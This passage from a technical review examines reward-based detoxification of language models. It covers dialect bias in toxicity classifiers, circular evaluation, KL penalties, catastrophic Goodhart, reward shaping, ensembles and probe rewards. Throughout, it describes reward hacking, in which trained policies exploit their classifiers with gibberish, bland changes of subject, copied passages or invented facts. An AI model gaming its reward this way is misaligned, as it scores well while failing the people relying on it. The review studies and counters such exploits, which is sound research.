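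"Detoxifying Language Models Risks Marginalizing Minority Voices" has a better controlled dialect comparison than Welbl and colleagues' study, because it pairs each tweet in African-American English with an equivalent in White-aligned English. Before detoxification, perplexity was about three times as high on the African-American versions. With GeDi, which steers the output with a second, smaller language model, it was almost 400 times as high at the strongest setting. Crowd workers also compared detoxified completions of 50 prompts in each dialect with the original GPT-2's. They found the detoxified text less toxic, but it drifted off topic more when the prompt was in African-American English.

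Xu and colleagues trace the problem to the labels. They point to the excess of identity words in toxic comments, which Dixon and colleagues had found, and to annotators who don't know the dialect and mistake it for abuse.

Perspective's scores can also mislead about which prompts lead to toxic text. When Welbl and colleagues prompted the standard model with tweets, at least one of its continuations scored as toxic for 72 percent of prompts in African-American English and 59 percent of those in White-aligned English. After strict data filtering, the figures were 22 and 14 percent. Human raters saw little difference between the dialects, with average toxicity of 0.11 and 0.10 before filtering and 0.02 and 0.04 after. With only 100 samples per setting, a modest difference could have gone undetected.

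### Why a small rise in loss doesn't rule out bias

A large gap in loss between groups is evidence of bias, but Welbl and colleagues prove that a small one is not evidence of fairness. Suppose a program samples texts from a model with distribution p(x) and accepts each text with probability c(x), trying again after every rejection. The distribution of its output is

p_c(x) = p(x) c(x) / Z

where Z is the average acceptance probability, which cannot exceed 1. If c(x) is never below some small number ε, then p_c(x) is at least ε p(x). For a text of n tokens, the loss per token therefore rises by at most

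(1/n) ln(1/ε)

Suppose a filter treated every text about a female actor as toxic and accepted only one in a hundred million. Since ln(10^8) is 18.4, the loss would rise by at most 0.18 per token on a 100-token text about a female actor, and by at most 0.04 on a 500-token text. The system would almost never write about female actors, but the loss would barely change. When Welbl and colleagues bounded the effect of picking the least toxic of four samples, they found increases of no more than 0.09 to 0.13 for every group. These figures offer little reassurance, because they would have been small even with a badly biased classifier.

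The same reasoning applies to a policy trained on a reward. Because Z(x) is at most exp(r_max/β), the optimal policy can make a text less probable by a factor of at most exp((r_max − r_min)/β), which is also the limit on how much more probable it can make one. With rewards between 0 and 1 and β = 0.1, that factor is about 22,000, yet a reduction that large would raise the loss on a 100-token text by only 0.1 per token. Measuring loss on text about different groups can therefore reveal a problem with a detoxified policy, but a good result doesn't rule one out.

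### What carries over to a toxicity reward

The bias Xu and colleagues describe comes from the classifier, so a policy trained on the same scores is also rewarded for avoiding harmless text about minorities. The share of false alarms should grow here too. Once the policy has stopped writing most plainly toxic text, differences in reward come increasingly from the classifier's mistakes, and further training teaches the policy to avoid harmless words like "spiciness".

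The loss figures for data filtering don't show how much damage a toxicity reward would do, and they may overstate it. Filtering removes most of the text a model could have learned from, while reinforcement learning starts from a model already trained on it, and a KL penalty limits how much of that knowledge training can undo.

PPO carries a greater risk of exploits than choosing among four samples. Choosing among four samples cannot make any text more than four times as probable, so the KL divergence from the original model is at most ln 4, or 1.39 nats. PPO often moves a policy much further, so that it produces text that the original model would almost never write and on which nobody has tested the classifier.

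### Policies trained on toxicity rewards

In *Reward Modeling for Mitigating Toxicity in Transformer-based Language Models*, Faal, Schmitt and Yu (2022) trained the smallest GPT-2 with PPO and let it move 18 nats from the reference model over continuations of at most 20 tokens. Their reward came from a BERT classifier that learned to identify toxicity and also mentions of gender, religion, race and sexual orientation. They hoped that learning both would stop the classifier from treating the mentions as toxic.

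Perspective graded the result. On toxic prompts, the chance of at least one toxic text in 20 fell from 70 to 4 percent, and on non-toxic prompts from 23 to 0.5 percent. Faal and colleagues also used Wikipedia-based prompts about different groups:

| Subject of the prompt | Chance of a toxic text in 20, before and after | Perplexity of the output, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| Women | 52% → 2.2% | 71 → 78 |
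| Men | 43% → 2.0% | 73 → 76 |
| European Americans | 37% → 1.8% | 84 → 83 |
| African Americans | 45% → 1.8% | 83 → 78 |
| Asian Americans | 37% → 3.4% | 81 → 79 |
| Latino Americans | 43% → 2.0% | 81 → 74 |
| Religion | 45% → 2.0% | 71 → 95 |

Toxicity scores fell sharply for every group, and perplexity rose substantially only for religion. This doesn't contradict Xu and colleagues, who tested how well a detoxified model predicted text that people had written, while Faal and colleagues measured the fluency of their policy's own text. A policy that answered every prompt about African Americans with a bland, fluent change of subject would score well on fluency. It is also unclear whether the identity training helped the policy. It raised the classifier's F1 on toxic comments from 0.77 to 0.89, but Faal and colleagues didn't train a comparison policy with the simpler classifier.

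Without the KL penalty, the policy wrote fragments such as "cour cour cour" and "Recomm Recomm Recomm". In three of the five printed samples, the gibberish was mixed with official phrases such as "the government said today" or "the report said", presumably because news reports about governments seldom score as toxic. With the penalty, the text was readable but sometimes oddly businesslike. For example, the policy continued the prompt "I am 99 percent sure it was someone being" with "advisor, guiding the team, and responsible for the team's budget". No human raters judged the outputs produced with or without the penalty.

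*Quark* (Lu, Welleck and colleagues, 2022) used human raters. Its method samples texts from GPT-2 large, sorts them by reward into five equal groups, and puts a marker for the group before each text. The model then learns to predict the texts in the ordinary way, with a KL penalty. To get low-toxicity text, the researcher starts with the marker for the highest-reward group. The method resembles the conditional training that Korbak and colleagues later used in pretraining, except that Quark's model keeps generating new texts to learn from.

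The Perspective toxicity classifier both supplied the reward and graded the output. On 10,000 non-toxic prompts, the chance that at least one of 25 generated texts was toxic fell from 52.0 percent to 3.5 percent with Quark and 4.4 percent with PPO. Perplexity rose from 11.3 to 12.5 with Quark and 14.3 with PPO. The number of distinct word pairs relative to text length fell from 0.85 to 0.80 with both methods.

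When Lu and colleagues trained a variant only on the best-scoring group, the chance of a toxic text on their validation prompts dropped to 1.4 percent, compared with 3.5 percent for the full method. A researcher who looked only at toxicity would have chosen this variant, but the share of distinct word pairs fell from 0.79 to 0.43 and perplexity rose from 12.7 to 21.9.

Human raters compared pairs of texts on 100 prompts and judged Quark's text less toxic than GPT-2's in 21 percent of comparisons and more toxic in 7 percent. Quark tied with PPO, at 12 percent each way. It also tied with DAPT, a model given extra training on non-toxic text, although Perspective's scores implied that DAPT had a 36 percent chance of producing at least one toxic text in 25, about ten times Quark's chance. Lu and colleagues' statement that raters found Quark less toxic than every alternative is therefore not true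 of PPO or DAPT on these prompts. Quark did beat both models on a separate set of story prompts, by 15 percent to 8 and 16 percent to 10.

The tie with DAPT doesn't prove that Perspective was wrong, because the comparison was too small to measure a tenfold difference between rare events. If every prompt carried the same risk, DAPT's 36 percent chance of producing a toxic text in 25 attempts would mean that about 1.8 percent of its texts were toxic, and Quark's 3.5 percent chance would mean 0.14 percent. With two samples per prompt, raters would have seen three or four toxic texts from DAPT and probably none from Quark, which is only enough to confirm that both models are usually harmless.

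### Toxicity experiments since 2025

*Reducing the Probability of Undesirable Outputs in Language Models Using Probabilistic Inference* (2025) studies rare failures in DistilGPT2, a compressed GPT-2, trained with a toxicity classifier's raw output for the non-toxic class as the reward. It reports that several training methods reached nearly the same average reward but left different numbers of very low-scoring texts. As a policy improves, it seldom samples its worst outputs, so ordinary reinforcement learning has few chances to make them rarer. The paper's proposed method, RePULSe, seeks out these outputs during training and left fewer of them. The experiment used the same classifier to compute the reward and to identify bad outputs.

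*RL-IF* (Liu, Tang and colleagues, 2026) aims to make PPO more efficient. It estimates how the final policy would have changed if training had left out a particular sample, including the sample's effects on later rounds, and uses an approximation of this estimate to discard samples that lower the expected reward. In the paper's toxicity experiment, this method trained faster and ended with better results than standard PPO. Because the reward comes from the classifier, the method makes the policy better at scoring well on the classifier, even where the classifier is wrong.

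A policy can also lower its toxicity score by changing the subject, most visibly when the task is to rewrite an offensive sentence politely. *Text Detoxification* (2025) therefore combines a BERT classifier's non-toxicity probability with a measure of how well the output preserves the original meaning. It trains with GRPO, a relative of PPO that compares each output's reward with those of other outputs for the same input. Most of the experiments above have the model continue a prompt, which leaves no original meaning to preserve, so they have no direct equivalent of this check.

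New results are still hard to compare with old ones. *Learning Tractable Distributions Of Language Model Continuations* (2025) lists a 2.6 percent chance of a toxic text for DPO and 1.6 percent for its own decoding method, next to 4.4 percent for PPO and 3.5 percent for Quark. The PPO and Quark rows match those of Lu and colleagues exactly, but the row for untrained GPT-2 large gives 25.4 percent and a perplexity of 25.57, where Lu and colleagues had 52.0 percent and 11.31. In the newer table, PPO therefore appears to have made GPT-2 more fluent, whereas Lu and colleagues found the opposite. The rows evidently come from different measurements, so the small differences between the best methods mean little.

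### Circular evaluation

Evaluation is circular when the same scorer helps to produce a model and then grades it. Hartmann and colleagues describe researchers using Perspective to label training data, training models on those labels, and then testing the models with Perspective. Other projects also used it to filter training documents. The scorer's errors then look like improvements in the model. For example, if Perspective wrongly treats a dialect as toxic, a model that has stopped using the dialect gets a better grade.

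Lu and colleagues used Perspective both to compute the reward and to evaluate the results. Welbl and colleagues trained a separate BERT classifier for their output filter to avoid this overlap. Their data filter did use Perspective, though, so the automatic results for that intervention were circular and the human ratings were the real test.

A second classifier helps measure the real drop in toxicity only to the extent that its errors differ from those of the classifier used as the reward. Suppose a classifier's score equals the toxicity people would perceive plus an error, and training against it lowers the average score by 30 points, 20 from perceived toxicity and 10 from the error. A second classifier with unrelated errors would measure a drop of 20, which is correct. If its error tends to move by 0.6 points for every point of the first classifier's error, it would measure a drop of 26.

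Experiments by Li and colleagues allow a rough comparison. They graded with Perspective but took their rewards from a different classifier. They reran PPO and Quark in the same way and, like Lu and colleagues, used GPT-2 large and non-toxic test prompts.

| Method | Source of the reward | Chance of a toxic text in 25, by Perspective | Perplexity | Distinct three-word sequences |
|---|---|---|---|---|
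| Untrained GPT-2 large | – | 52.0% | 11.3 | 0.85 |
| PPO, Lu and colleagues | Perspective | 4.4% | 14.3 | 0.84 |
| Quark, Lu and colleagues | Perspective | 3.5% | 12.5 | 0.84 |
| PPO, Li and colleagues | Separate classifier | 13.0% | 18.2 | 0.82 |
| Quark, Li and colleagues | Separate classifier | 11.8% | 17.2 | 0.81 |
| Token-level rewards, Li and colleagues | Separate classifier | 10.5% | 15.5 | 0.80 |

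For both PPO and Quark, the chance of a toxic text was about three times as high with a separate reward classifier as with Perspective as the reward. Some of that gap is probably improvement in Perspective's scores without a matching drop in toxicity. But the separate classifier may have been worse, and the two teams' training settings may have differed. Changes in Perspective probably don't explain the gap, since the known retraining mostly lowered scores over time.

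Even the 13.0 percent may be too favourable. The separate classifier was trained on comments labelled for a Jigsaw competition, as was the one used by Faal and colleagues. Hartmann and colleagues note that such labels usually come from the same annotation scheme as Perspective's training data. If so, agreement between the two classifiers shows that both learned the scheme, including any tendency among annotators to mark identity words or African-American English as toxic. Detoxify has the same weakness when used as a second classifier to check the results.

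Hu and colleagues do not use Perspective at all. At every PPO step, they grade the policy's replies to 500 held-out prompts with a second hate-speech classifier, da-electra-hatespeech-detection. Its developers built it for Danish, but the prompts are in English. Its errors are probably less correlated with the reward classifier's, but it is also much less likely to recognise toxic English.

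## Ways to keep a policy from exploiting the classifier

The usual safeguard against exploits is the KL penalty, and the hard part is choosing its coefficient, β. If β is too small, the policy can write gibberish or stock praise, and if it is too large, the policy learns little. In some runs, Ziegler and colleagues instead set a target KL divergence and let a controller adjust β to reach it.

### Holding the policy at a set distance

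After each batch, the controller measures how far the KL divergence is from the target, as a fraction of the target. It limits this error to between −0.2 and 0.2 and changes β by a tenth of it:

e_t = clip((KL_t − KL_target) / KL_target, −0.2, 0.2)

β_(t+1) = β_t (1 + 0.1 e_t)

Suppose β is 0.100, the policy is at 13 nats, and the target is 10 nats, which Ziegler and colleagues used for their sentiment task with human labels. The error is 0.3, which the rule caps at 0.2, so β rises to 0.102. At 9 nats the error would be −0.1 and β would fall to 0.099. These steps are small, but β can double in 35 batches, and a run of two million samples has almost 2,000 batches.

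The controller makes runs comparable, but it doesn't prevent a policy from exploiting the classifier within the 10-nat limit. If a policy always writes the same sentence, its KL divergence is minus the log of that sentence's probability under the reference model. The policy can therefore stay within the limit while answering every prompt with a sentence that the reference model writes about once in 22,000 times. The controller also lowers β whenever the KL divergence is below the target, so a policy that would have settled at 4 nats with a fixed β continues to 10, even if exploits are the only remaining way to raise the score.

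### When no penalty is strong enough

If the classifier's errors are extreme enough, a KL penalty can fail at any strength. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, treat the reward as the sum of a text's true quality and an error. What matters is how quickly very large errors become rare. A random quantity X is heavy-tailed if, for every a > 0,

e^(ax) P(X > x) → ∞ as x → ∞

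This means that extreme values become rare more slowly than any exponential curve.

The proof constructs a policy that exploits such a tail. Pick a high reward t, and let the policy write texts with rewards above t a fraction c/t of the time. Otherwise it writes as the reference model does. The average reward rises by about c or more, because c/t times t is c. The KL divergence is roughly

(c/t) log((c/t) / P(X > t))

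The table uses c = 10 and compares a heavy tail, where P(X > t) = t^(−3), with a light one, where P(X > t) = e^(−t).

| Reward threshold t | Share of output above t | KL divergence, heavy tail | KL divergence, light tail |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 10% | 1.06 | 9.7 |
| 1,000 | 1% | 0.15 | 9.9 |
| 10,000 | 0.1% | 0.02 | 10.0 |

The gain always requires a KL divergence of about 10 nats with the light tail, but the required divergence shrinks towards zero with the heavy tail. In the last row, the policy's output is unchanged 99.9 percent of the time, so its text is hardly any better, yet its average reward has risen by at least 10. Raising β doesn't help, because a higher threshold shrinks the penalty further. Kwa and colleagues call this outcome catastrophic Goodhart, after Goodhart's law that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target.

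The theorem shows that such policies exist, but training may not find them. In the last row of the heavy-tailed example, the reference model writes a text above the threshold once in a trillion samples, so PPO would have to reach such texts through a series of less extreme ones. Kwa and colleagues think a controller with a target KL makes the problem more likely. Once the average reward is very high, the policy can gain more by making its rare exploits more extreme than by keeping the rest of its output good.

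Kwa and colleagues also prove that weakening the penalty raises average quality without limit if quality and error are independent and both light-tailed, and quality has no upper limit. Independence is a strong assumption. They give an example in which the error averages zero at every level of quality, but varies widely for mediocre texts and is zero for all others. Selecting for ever higher scores then picks almost only mediocre texts.

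"Catastrophic Goodhart" tests whether rewards are heavy-tailed or light-tailed in practice. It used Starling 7B-alpha, a preference-trained reward model, to score 16,000 texts from a Llama chat model, and the scores were roughly normal, which means light-tailed. It also searched for strings with unusually high rewards. A policy that used the best string 1 percent of the time would have a KL divergence of 13.35 nats from the original model and would gain only about 0.02 in average reward. A stronger search might have found strings that are easier to exploit.

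### Heavy tails in classifier scores

A reward equal to the classifier's probability cannot be heavy-tailed, because probability is at most 1. Log odds have no such limit. Any given network's log odds do have a maximum, but they can still follow a heavy-tailed pattern up to it.

A log-odds reward can cause problems even when its distribution has a light tail. The optimal policy divides by Z(x), the reference model's average of exp(r/β). If texts become ten times rarer for every two-point increase in log odds, this average converges only when β is above 2/ln 10, or about 0.87. Below that value, the few texts with the highest scores dominate the average.

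A calibrated classifier's errors would at least be light-tailed. Of the texts it gives log odds of t, only one in 1 + e^t would be negative, so the share of misjudged texts scoring above t would fall at least as fast as e^(−t). At log odds of 8, it would misjudge about one text in 3,000. But researchers can check calibration only on texts common enough to appear in a sample. The policy that Ziegler and colleagues trained without a penalty produced gibberish that scored about +8 on average. Their reference model would almost never have written it, so a check on that model's samples would probably have missed it.

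### Limiting extreme scores

A researcher can keep log odds and still bound the reward by capping scores at a ceiling. In the earlier example of story endings, weddings had log odds of 5 and other happy events had 3. With a ceiling of 3, both would earn the same reward, and weddings would stay 200 times rarer than other happy endings at every β. Setting the ceiling well requires knowing roughly where the score stops tracking quality. Good and bad texts that reach the ceiling also earn the same reward, so the KL penalty favours whichever the reference model is more likely to write.

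In *Interpreting Learned Feedback Patterns in Large Language Models*, Marks, Abdullah and colleagues (2023) limited the reward on the IMDb sentiment task. They scored each text using a list of words that people had rated from −4 to +4, adding up the ratings, dividing by 5 and clipping the result to between −10 and 10. A word rated 2.5 adds 0.5, so 20 such words reach the maximum and more positive words don't increase the reward. PPO training collapsed without these limits.

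However, these limits hardly restrict the optimal policy. With a range of 20 and the β of 0.5 that Marks and colleagues used, that policy could still make a text e^40 (about 2 × 10^17) times as probable as before. The clipping probably helped by steadying PPO's updates.

*Reward Shaping to Mitigate Reward Hacking in RLHF* (Fu, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) compared several ways of limiting rewards. The researchers trained Gemma2-2B, a small Google model, using PPO and a reward model trained on preferences. Another language model, DeepSeek-V3, then compared the trained models' responses with those of the starting model. The win rates below are adjusted for response length.

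| Treatment of the reward | Win rate after one pass through the data | Average length |
|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 50.0% | 899 |
| None | 0.1% | 2,008 |
| Clipped to within one standard deviation of the running mean | 0.0% | 3,096 |
| Rescaled by the running mean and standard deviation | 0.03% | 3,183 |
| Rescaled to between the running minimum and maximum | 67.0% | 1,159 |
| Sigmoid of the difference from a reference answer's reward | 70.8% | 1,207 |

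Clipping failed completely here, probably because its limits moved with the running mean. As the policy found higher-scoring texts, the mean rose and the ceiling rose with it. In a separate test, a fixed ceiling of 5 reduced exploits.

The best method in the table computes

r_new = sigmoid(r − r_ref)

where r_ref is the reward of an answer from the starting model to the same prompt. By the Bradley–Terry formula, this is the predicted chance that a person would prefer the policy's answer to that one. The reward rises fastest at the start of training, when the two answers are about equally good, and then levels off.

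The same formula would remove the main drawback of using a classifier's probability as the reward. When a policy starts with very low scores, the probability barely rises as the policy improves. With the formula, if the reference text has log odds of −6, an improvement from −6 to −5 raises the reward from 0.50 to 0.73, and the reward still cannot exceed 1.

Some of the benefit that Fu and colleagues found from the sigmoid may be unrelated to exploits. PPO uses a second network, the critic, to predict the expected reward, and very large rewards make that prediction harder to learn. The sigmoid helped less with GRPO, which has no critic.

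### Stopping in time

Exploits tend to appear late in training, so researchers can also stop early. Fu and colleagues found that with the sigmoid reward, the win rate stayed high around the point where the training reward levelled off, which made the plateau a usable signal to stop. An unshaped reward keeps rising while the text gets worse, so it doesn't provide this signal.

In that case, the signal to stop training has to come from something other than the reward. *Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF* (2025) stopped training when a separate detector found signs of exploits. GPT-4 judged the results with Llama2-7B to be better than those from training with a KL penalty. The paper's explanation is that the penalty restricts the policy throughout training, even while the reward is still a good guide.

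*EvalStop* (2026) uses scores on separate evaluation tasks to decide when to stop training. In simulations of healthy and reward-exploiting runs, 98 percent of the runs it flagged were exploiting the reward, and it wrongly flagged 1.5 percent of the healthy ones. It reduced wasted computation by 22 percent on workloads consisting mostly of RLHF. Two simpler rules, stopping at a fixed point and stopping when the loss levelled off, either interrupted far too many healthy runs or caught only half as many bad ones. Real training records may be messier than simulated ones.

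For a narrow classifier, the obvious equivalent is a second classifier that isn't used in the reward, or a sample of human labels at each checkpoint. The second classifier is easy to run, but it misses any error it shares with the first. Human labels avoid that problem but are noisy in small numbers. Suppose people judge 80 percent of a policy's reviews to be positive at one checkpoint and 75 percent at the next. With 200 labels at each checkpoint, the standard error of the difference is about 4 points, so the fall could easily be chance. With 1,000 labels at each, it is 1.9 points, and the fall is fairly clear. Ten checkpoints would then take 10,000 labels, twice as many as Ziegler and colleagues needed to train a sentiment reward model.

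Researchers who have real examples of the target text, such as the one-star reviews in the *IDRF* experiment, can stop training when the policy's average score reaches that of the examples, a rule that takes fewer resources to apply.

### Averaging several classifiers

A text that fools one classifier may not fool another, so averaging their scores should make exploits harder to find. How much harder depends on whether the classifiers make the same mistakes. Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, start from the standard formula for J scorers whose errors all have variance σ² and an average correlation of ρ (here a correlation, not the reference model):

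variance of the average error = σ² (1/J + ρ(J − 1)/J)

Averaging the scores of J classifiers whose errors have pairwise correlation ρ gives the same error variance as averaging J / (1 + (J − 1)ρ) classifiers with uncorrelated errors. At a correlation of 0.5, ten classifiers reduce variance only as much as about 1.8 uncorrelated ones would, and adding more classifiers never reduces it further than two uncorrelated ones would.

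Suppose a program draws K texts and keeps the one with the highest average score. If large errors are no more common than in a normal distribution, the score overstates the chosen text's quality by at most √(2v log K) on average, where v is the variance of the average error. This calculation leaves out any error shared by every text for a prompt, because it can't affect which text is chosen. The table gives the limit for K = 100.

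| Scorers | Equivalent number of independent scorers | Largest average overstatement |
|---|---|---|
| One | 1 | 3.0σ |
| Ten, correlation 0.9 | 1.1 | 2.9σ |
| Ten, correlation 0.5 | 1.8 | 2.3σ |
| Ten, correlation 0 | 10 | 1.0σ |

Afrin and Shihab prove that scores alone can't reveal an error that all the classifiers share, so checking for disagreement between classifiers will miss it. If five toxicity classifiers all score a dialect 0.2 too high, their scores are the same as if text in that dialect really were more toxic. Only outside evidence, such as human labels, can distinguish the two cases. Noise in one set of labels looks like a shared classifier error, but two independent sets solve this problem because their noise is unrelated.

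Experiments fit this account. *Helping or Herding?* (Eisenstein, Nagpal and Agarwal, 2023) found that ensembles of preference-trained reward models reduced exploits but didn't eliminate them, because every member shared some errors. Ensembles worked better when their members had been pretrained separately than when they differed only in fine-tuning. In the comparison by Fu and colleagues, averaging the weights of several reward models gave a win rate of 60.7 percent, well above the rate with no treatment but below the rate with the sigmoid.

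Other rules for combining scores are stricter than averaging. *Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization* (2025) describes two by Coste and colleagues, one that lowers the reward when the scores differ and one that uses only the lowest score. If three classifiers gave a text rewards of 0.95, 0.90 and 0.20, the average would be 0.68 and the lowest score 0.20. Neither rule helps when all the classifiers are wrong in the same way.

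Toxicity classifiers that all learned from Jigsaw's labels make a poor ensemble. Adding one classifier trained on independently collected labels would help more than adding several more trained on the same comments.

### Retraining on the policy's own text

Correcting the classifier, which none of these methods does, requires people to label the texts it gets wrong, and those texts are easiest to find in the policy's output. In the earlier example of misread film reviews, someone who labelled 1,000 texts from the reference model would find about 10 negative reviews scored as positive, compared with about 290 in 1,000 texts from the optimal policy at β = 1. Training the classifier on these labels fits it to the text it now has to score.

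Ziegler and colleagues tested retraining a preference-trained reward model during fine-tuning. They retrained it 19 times in each run, always on all the labels collected so far, and timed the labelling so that three quarters of the new labels would arrive by the halfway point. The baseline used the same number of labels, but they were all collected before training, on the original model's outputs.

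On the sentiment task, raters chose the policy trained with fresh labels exactly as often as the one trained without them. They preferred the fresh-label policy for 65 percent of news article summaries and for 64 percent of Reddit summaries according to the results table, though the paper's introduction puts the Reddit figure at 71 percent. Ziegler and colleagues suggest that style tasks need little data anyway. The controller also kept the sentiment policy within about 10 nats of the reference model, so the old labels may still have covered most of what it wrote. Ziegler and colleagues didn't repeat the runs enough to rule out chance, even for summaries.

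Collecting labels during training was difficult. Sampling, labelling, reward-model training and PPO ran as one connected system, so a bug in any part stopped everything, and the team often had to switch back to old labels to find the fault. They recommended working in batches instead, keeping the reward model frozen while the policy trains and collecting new labels only afterwards. This is simpler, but any exploits the policy finds go uncorrected until the training run ends.

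Retraining a public classifier also removes most of the reasons for using one. The researcher has to pay for new labels, and laboratories no longer share the same reward. One round of retraining may not be enough, because a policy trained on the corrected classifier can learn to exploit new mistakes.

### Adding other rewards

If a reward leaves out a quality the researcher wants, the researcher has to add it, because retraining the classifier can't fix an incomplete goal. A sentiment reward, for example, ignores whether the text stays on the subject. *Fine-Grained Human Feedback Gives Better Rewards for Language Model Training* tests a combined reward on long answers to factual questions. The policy, a T5-large model, receives a question with background passages. Three classifiers trained on human labels score its answer for relevance, factual accuracy and completeness, and the reward is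 a weighted sum of the scores. The researchers removed the scores one at a time to see what each contributed.

| Rewards used in training | Relevance | Accuracy | Completeness | Average length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.514 | 0.735 | 0.065 | 97 |
| All three | 0.516 | 0.825 | 0.266 | 102 |
| No relevance | 0.249 | 0.771 | 0.742 | 179 |
| No accuracy | 0.716 | 0.640 | −0.177 | 78 |
| No completeness | 0.565 | 0.799 | 0.123 | 94 |

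Each time a score was left out of the reward, the policy gave up the quality that score measured to gain on another. It copied long stretches of the passages when the relevance score was missing, which made its answers very complete but mostly irrelevant. Without the accuracy score, it answered briefly from memory and invented facts.

These classifiers were not very accurate. The relevance classifier was right 70 percent of the time and the accuracy classifier 78 percent, while the completeness scorer picked the better of two answers 71 percent of the time. People still preferred the answers of a policy trained on all three together to those of a policy trained on overall preferences, by 30.5 percent to 24.5 percent, with the rest tied. One reason may be that exploiting one score often lowers another.

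The weights strongly affect the policy's answers. Lowering the weight on relevance from 0.4 to 0.2 increased the average answer length from 75 to 110 and raised the accuracy score from 0.76 to 0.86. No weighting is correct in itself, so the researcher has to decide how much irrelevance to accept in exchange for fewer errors.

Adding scores allows a high score on one quality to make up for a low score on another. Suppose one review scores 0.99 for sentiment and 0.30 for relevance, and another scores 0.60 for both. The first has the higher average, 0.645 against 0.60, but multiplying the scores gives the second the higher reward, 0.36 against about 0.30.

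A model rewarded only for avoiding harmful replies can succeed by refusing every request. *Rule Based Rewards for Language Model Safety* (Mu, Helyar and colleagues, 2024) describes OpenAI's attempt to reward safe behaviour more precisely. People write rules for good replies, such as that a refusal should not be judgmental, and a language model grades each reply against them. The method needs only a small amount of human data, and developers can change a rule without collecting a new set of labels. The trained model reached an F1 score of 97.1 on safety behaviour, compared with 91.7 for a baseline trained on human feedback. Mu and colleagues attribute the gain to a better balance between safety and usefulness.

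### Setting a limit instead of a weight

A weighted toxicity score always rewards lower toxicity, even when the policy's text is already harmless. The detoxification experiments suggest that further reductions then come increasingly from avoiding innocent words and topics. A researcher can prevent this by maximising helpfulness while requiring only that average toxicity stay below a limit.

The training reward becomes helpfulness minus λ times toxicity, and the program adjusts λ after each batch:

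λ ← max(0, λ + α (average toxicity − limit))

Suppose λ is 1.00, α is 0.5 and the limit is 0.05. If the policy's average toxicity score is 0.09, λ rises to 1.02. If the score is 0.03, λ falls to 0.99, and λ can reach zero if the score stays low. When λ is zero, the policy earns no extra reward by avoiding harmless texts that the classifier scores as toxic. However, the limit applies to the classifier's score, so toxic texts that the classifier misses don't count towards it.

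Beigi, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *IR3*, use this update rule to limit the exploits themselves. They compare replies from a trained policy with replies from the original model and fit a reward function that explains the difference. They split that function into many separate features and flag those whose contribution on known examples of exploits is at least two standard deviations above normal. Further training then holds the total contribution of the flagged features below a ceiling, typically 10 to 20 percent of what it was. They tested this alongside three other ways of using the flagged features. They report that more than 90 percent of the flagged features were real exploits and that the repaired models kept their other abilities to within 3 percent. The method can't prevent an exploit until someone has noticed it and collected examples.

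### Rewards read from a model's activations

The classifiers described so far read text. A probe is a small classifier that instead reads a language model's internal activations, the numbers the model computes while processing a text. Activations can contain information that the model doesn't express well in words, and a probe adds very little computation to a model that is already running.

Wehner and Fritz (2025), in *Probe-based Fine-tuning for reducing Toxicity*, compared a probe with a RoBERTa toxicity classifier as ways to choose training data for a version of Gemma-3-1B without alignment training. For each of 10,000 prompts, the model wrote five replies, and either the probe or the classifier chose the least and most toxic. Wehner and Fritz then trained the model on these pairs with DPO. The share of toxic replies fell from 23 percent to 14 percent with the probe and to 11 percent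 with the classifier. Averaging ten probes gave 15 percent, no better than a single probe.

These differences are too small to rank the methods. Wehner and Fritz tested 100 prompts in a single run of each method, which gives a standard error of about 3 points on each figure. The RoBERTa classifier also labelled the probes' training data and graded the results, so the comparison favoured the policy trained on that classifier's scores.

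In the same study, Wehner and Fritz used a probe without scoring finished texts. Gradients can pass through a probe into the language model, so the researchers added the probe's toxicity probability to the ordinary loss while training on toxic comments. The share of toxic replies still rose from 22 to 35 percent, only slightly below the 38 percent reached without the probe.

Probes look more useful for qualities that are expensive to judge. In *Small Language Models as Judges for Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Xie, Zhao and colleagues (2026) graded answers to science questions against lists of 6 to 11 criteria. They trained a probe on Qwen3-1.7B, a small open model, to judge one criterion at a time, using GPT-4o's labels. On a fixed set of answers, the probe had a macro-F1 (the average of the F1 scores for satisfied and unsatisfied criteria) of 0.835, compared with 0.443 when the same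 model was asked for its verdict in words.

Xie and colleagues then used the probe as the reward. The policy's score on the criteria rose from 0.232 to 0.643, compared with 0.594 when the reward came from an 8-billion-parameter model's written verdicts. Judging with the larger model took 10.7 times as long as judging with the probe.

*Features as Rewards* (Prasad, Watts and colleagues, 2026) is the most detailed test so far of a way to reduce false statements, or hallucinations, in long answers from Gemma-3-12B-IT. Gemini 2.5 Pro, with web search, first labelled claims in the model's answers as supported or false. The team at Goodfire, an interpretability company, then trained probes to predict these labels. One probe finds factual claims and another estimates whether each is false. When a claim seems likely to be false, the policy must keep, retract or correct it, and write any retraction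 or correction itself.

Two more probes score this reply, one for retractions and one for corrections. The reward is the probe's score multiplied by grades for legibility and staying on topic, which the original Gemma model gives as text. A multiplier is adjusted during training, much like λ above, to target 60 corrections for every 40 retractions. Without it, the policy could rely on retractions, which are easier.

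The complete system produced 58 percent fewer hallucinations than the original model. Most of that came from checking and correcting the answers as the policy wrote them:

| Source of the reduction | Percentage points |
|---|---|
| The trained policy makes fewer false claims by itself | 10 |
| Corrections placed in the answer make later claims more careful | 35 |
| Corrections and retractions fix the claims they address | 13 |

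These figures also depend on generating 32 candidate corrections for each suspect claim and using the probes to choose among them. When the original model, without reward training, wrote the corrections inside its answers, the reduction was about 31 percent. The reward therefore has a real but modest effect on the policy's own writing.

Prasad and colleagues looked for several exploits. The simplest would be to make fewer claims, but the trained policy made 63.4 per answer, compared with 63.6 for the original. In comparisons judged by Gemini, the trained policy's answers won 50.9 percent of the time, which suggests no large change in general quality. Scores on standard tests barely changed, except on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, where the score fell from 69.2 to 67.2. Repeated corrections inside an answer occasionally made the rest of it break down.

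The strongest argument for this approach is its low cost. Computing the probe rewards for the first 300 training steps cost about $3,800, while having Gemini check the same replies with web search would have cost an estimated $344,000. This makes it affordable to reward a quality that no cheap text classifier can judge. *Hallucination-Aware Multi-Agent RAG via Internal Attention Rewards* (2026) also uses a model's internal signals as a training reward. Earlier research had used such signals to detect false statements or to steer a model as it wrote.

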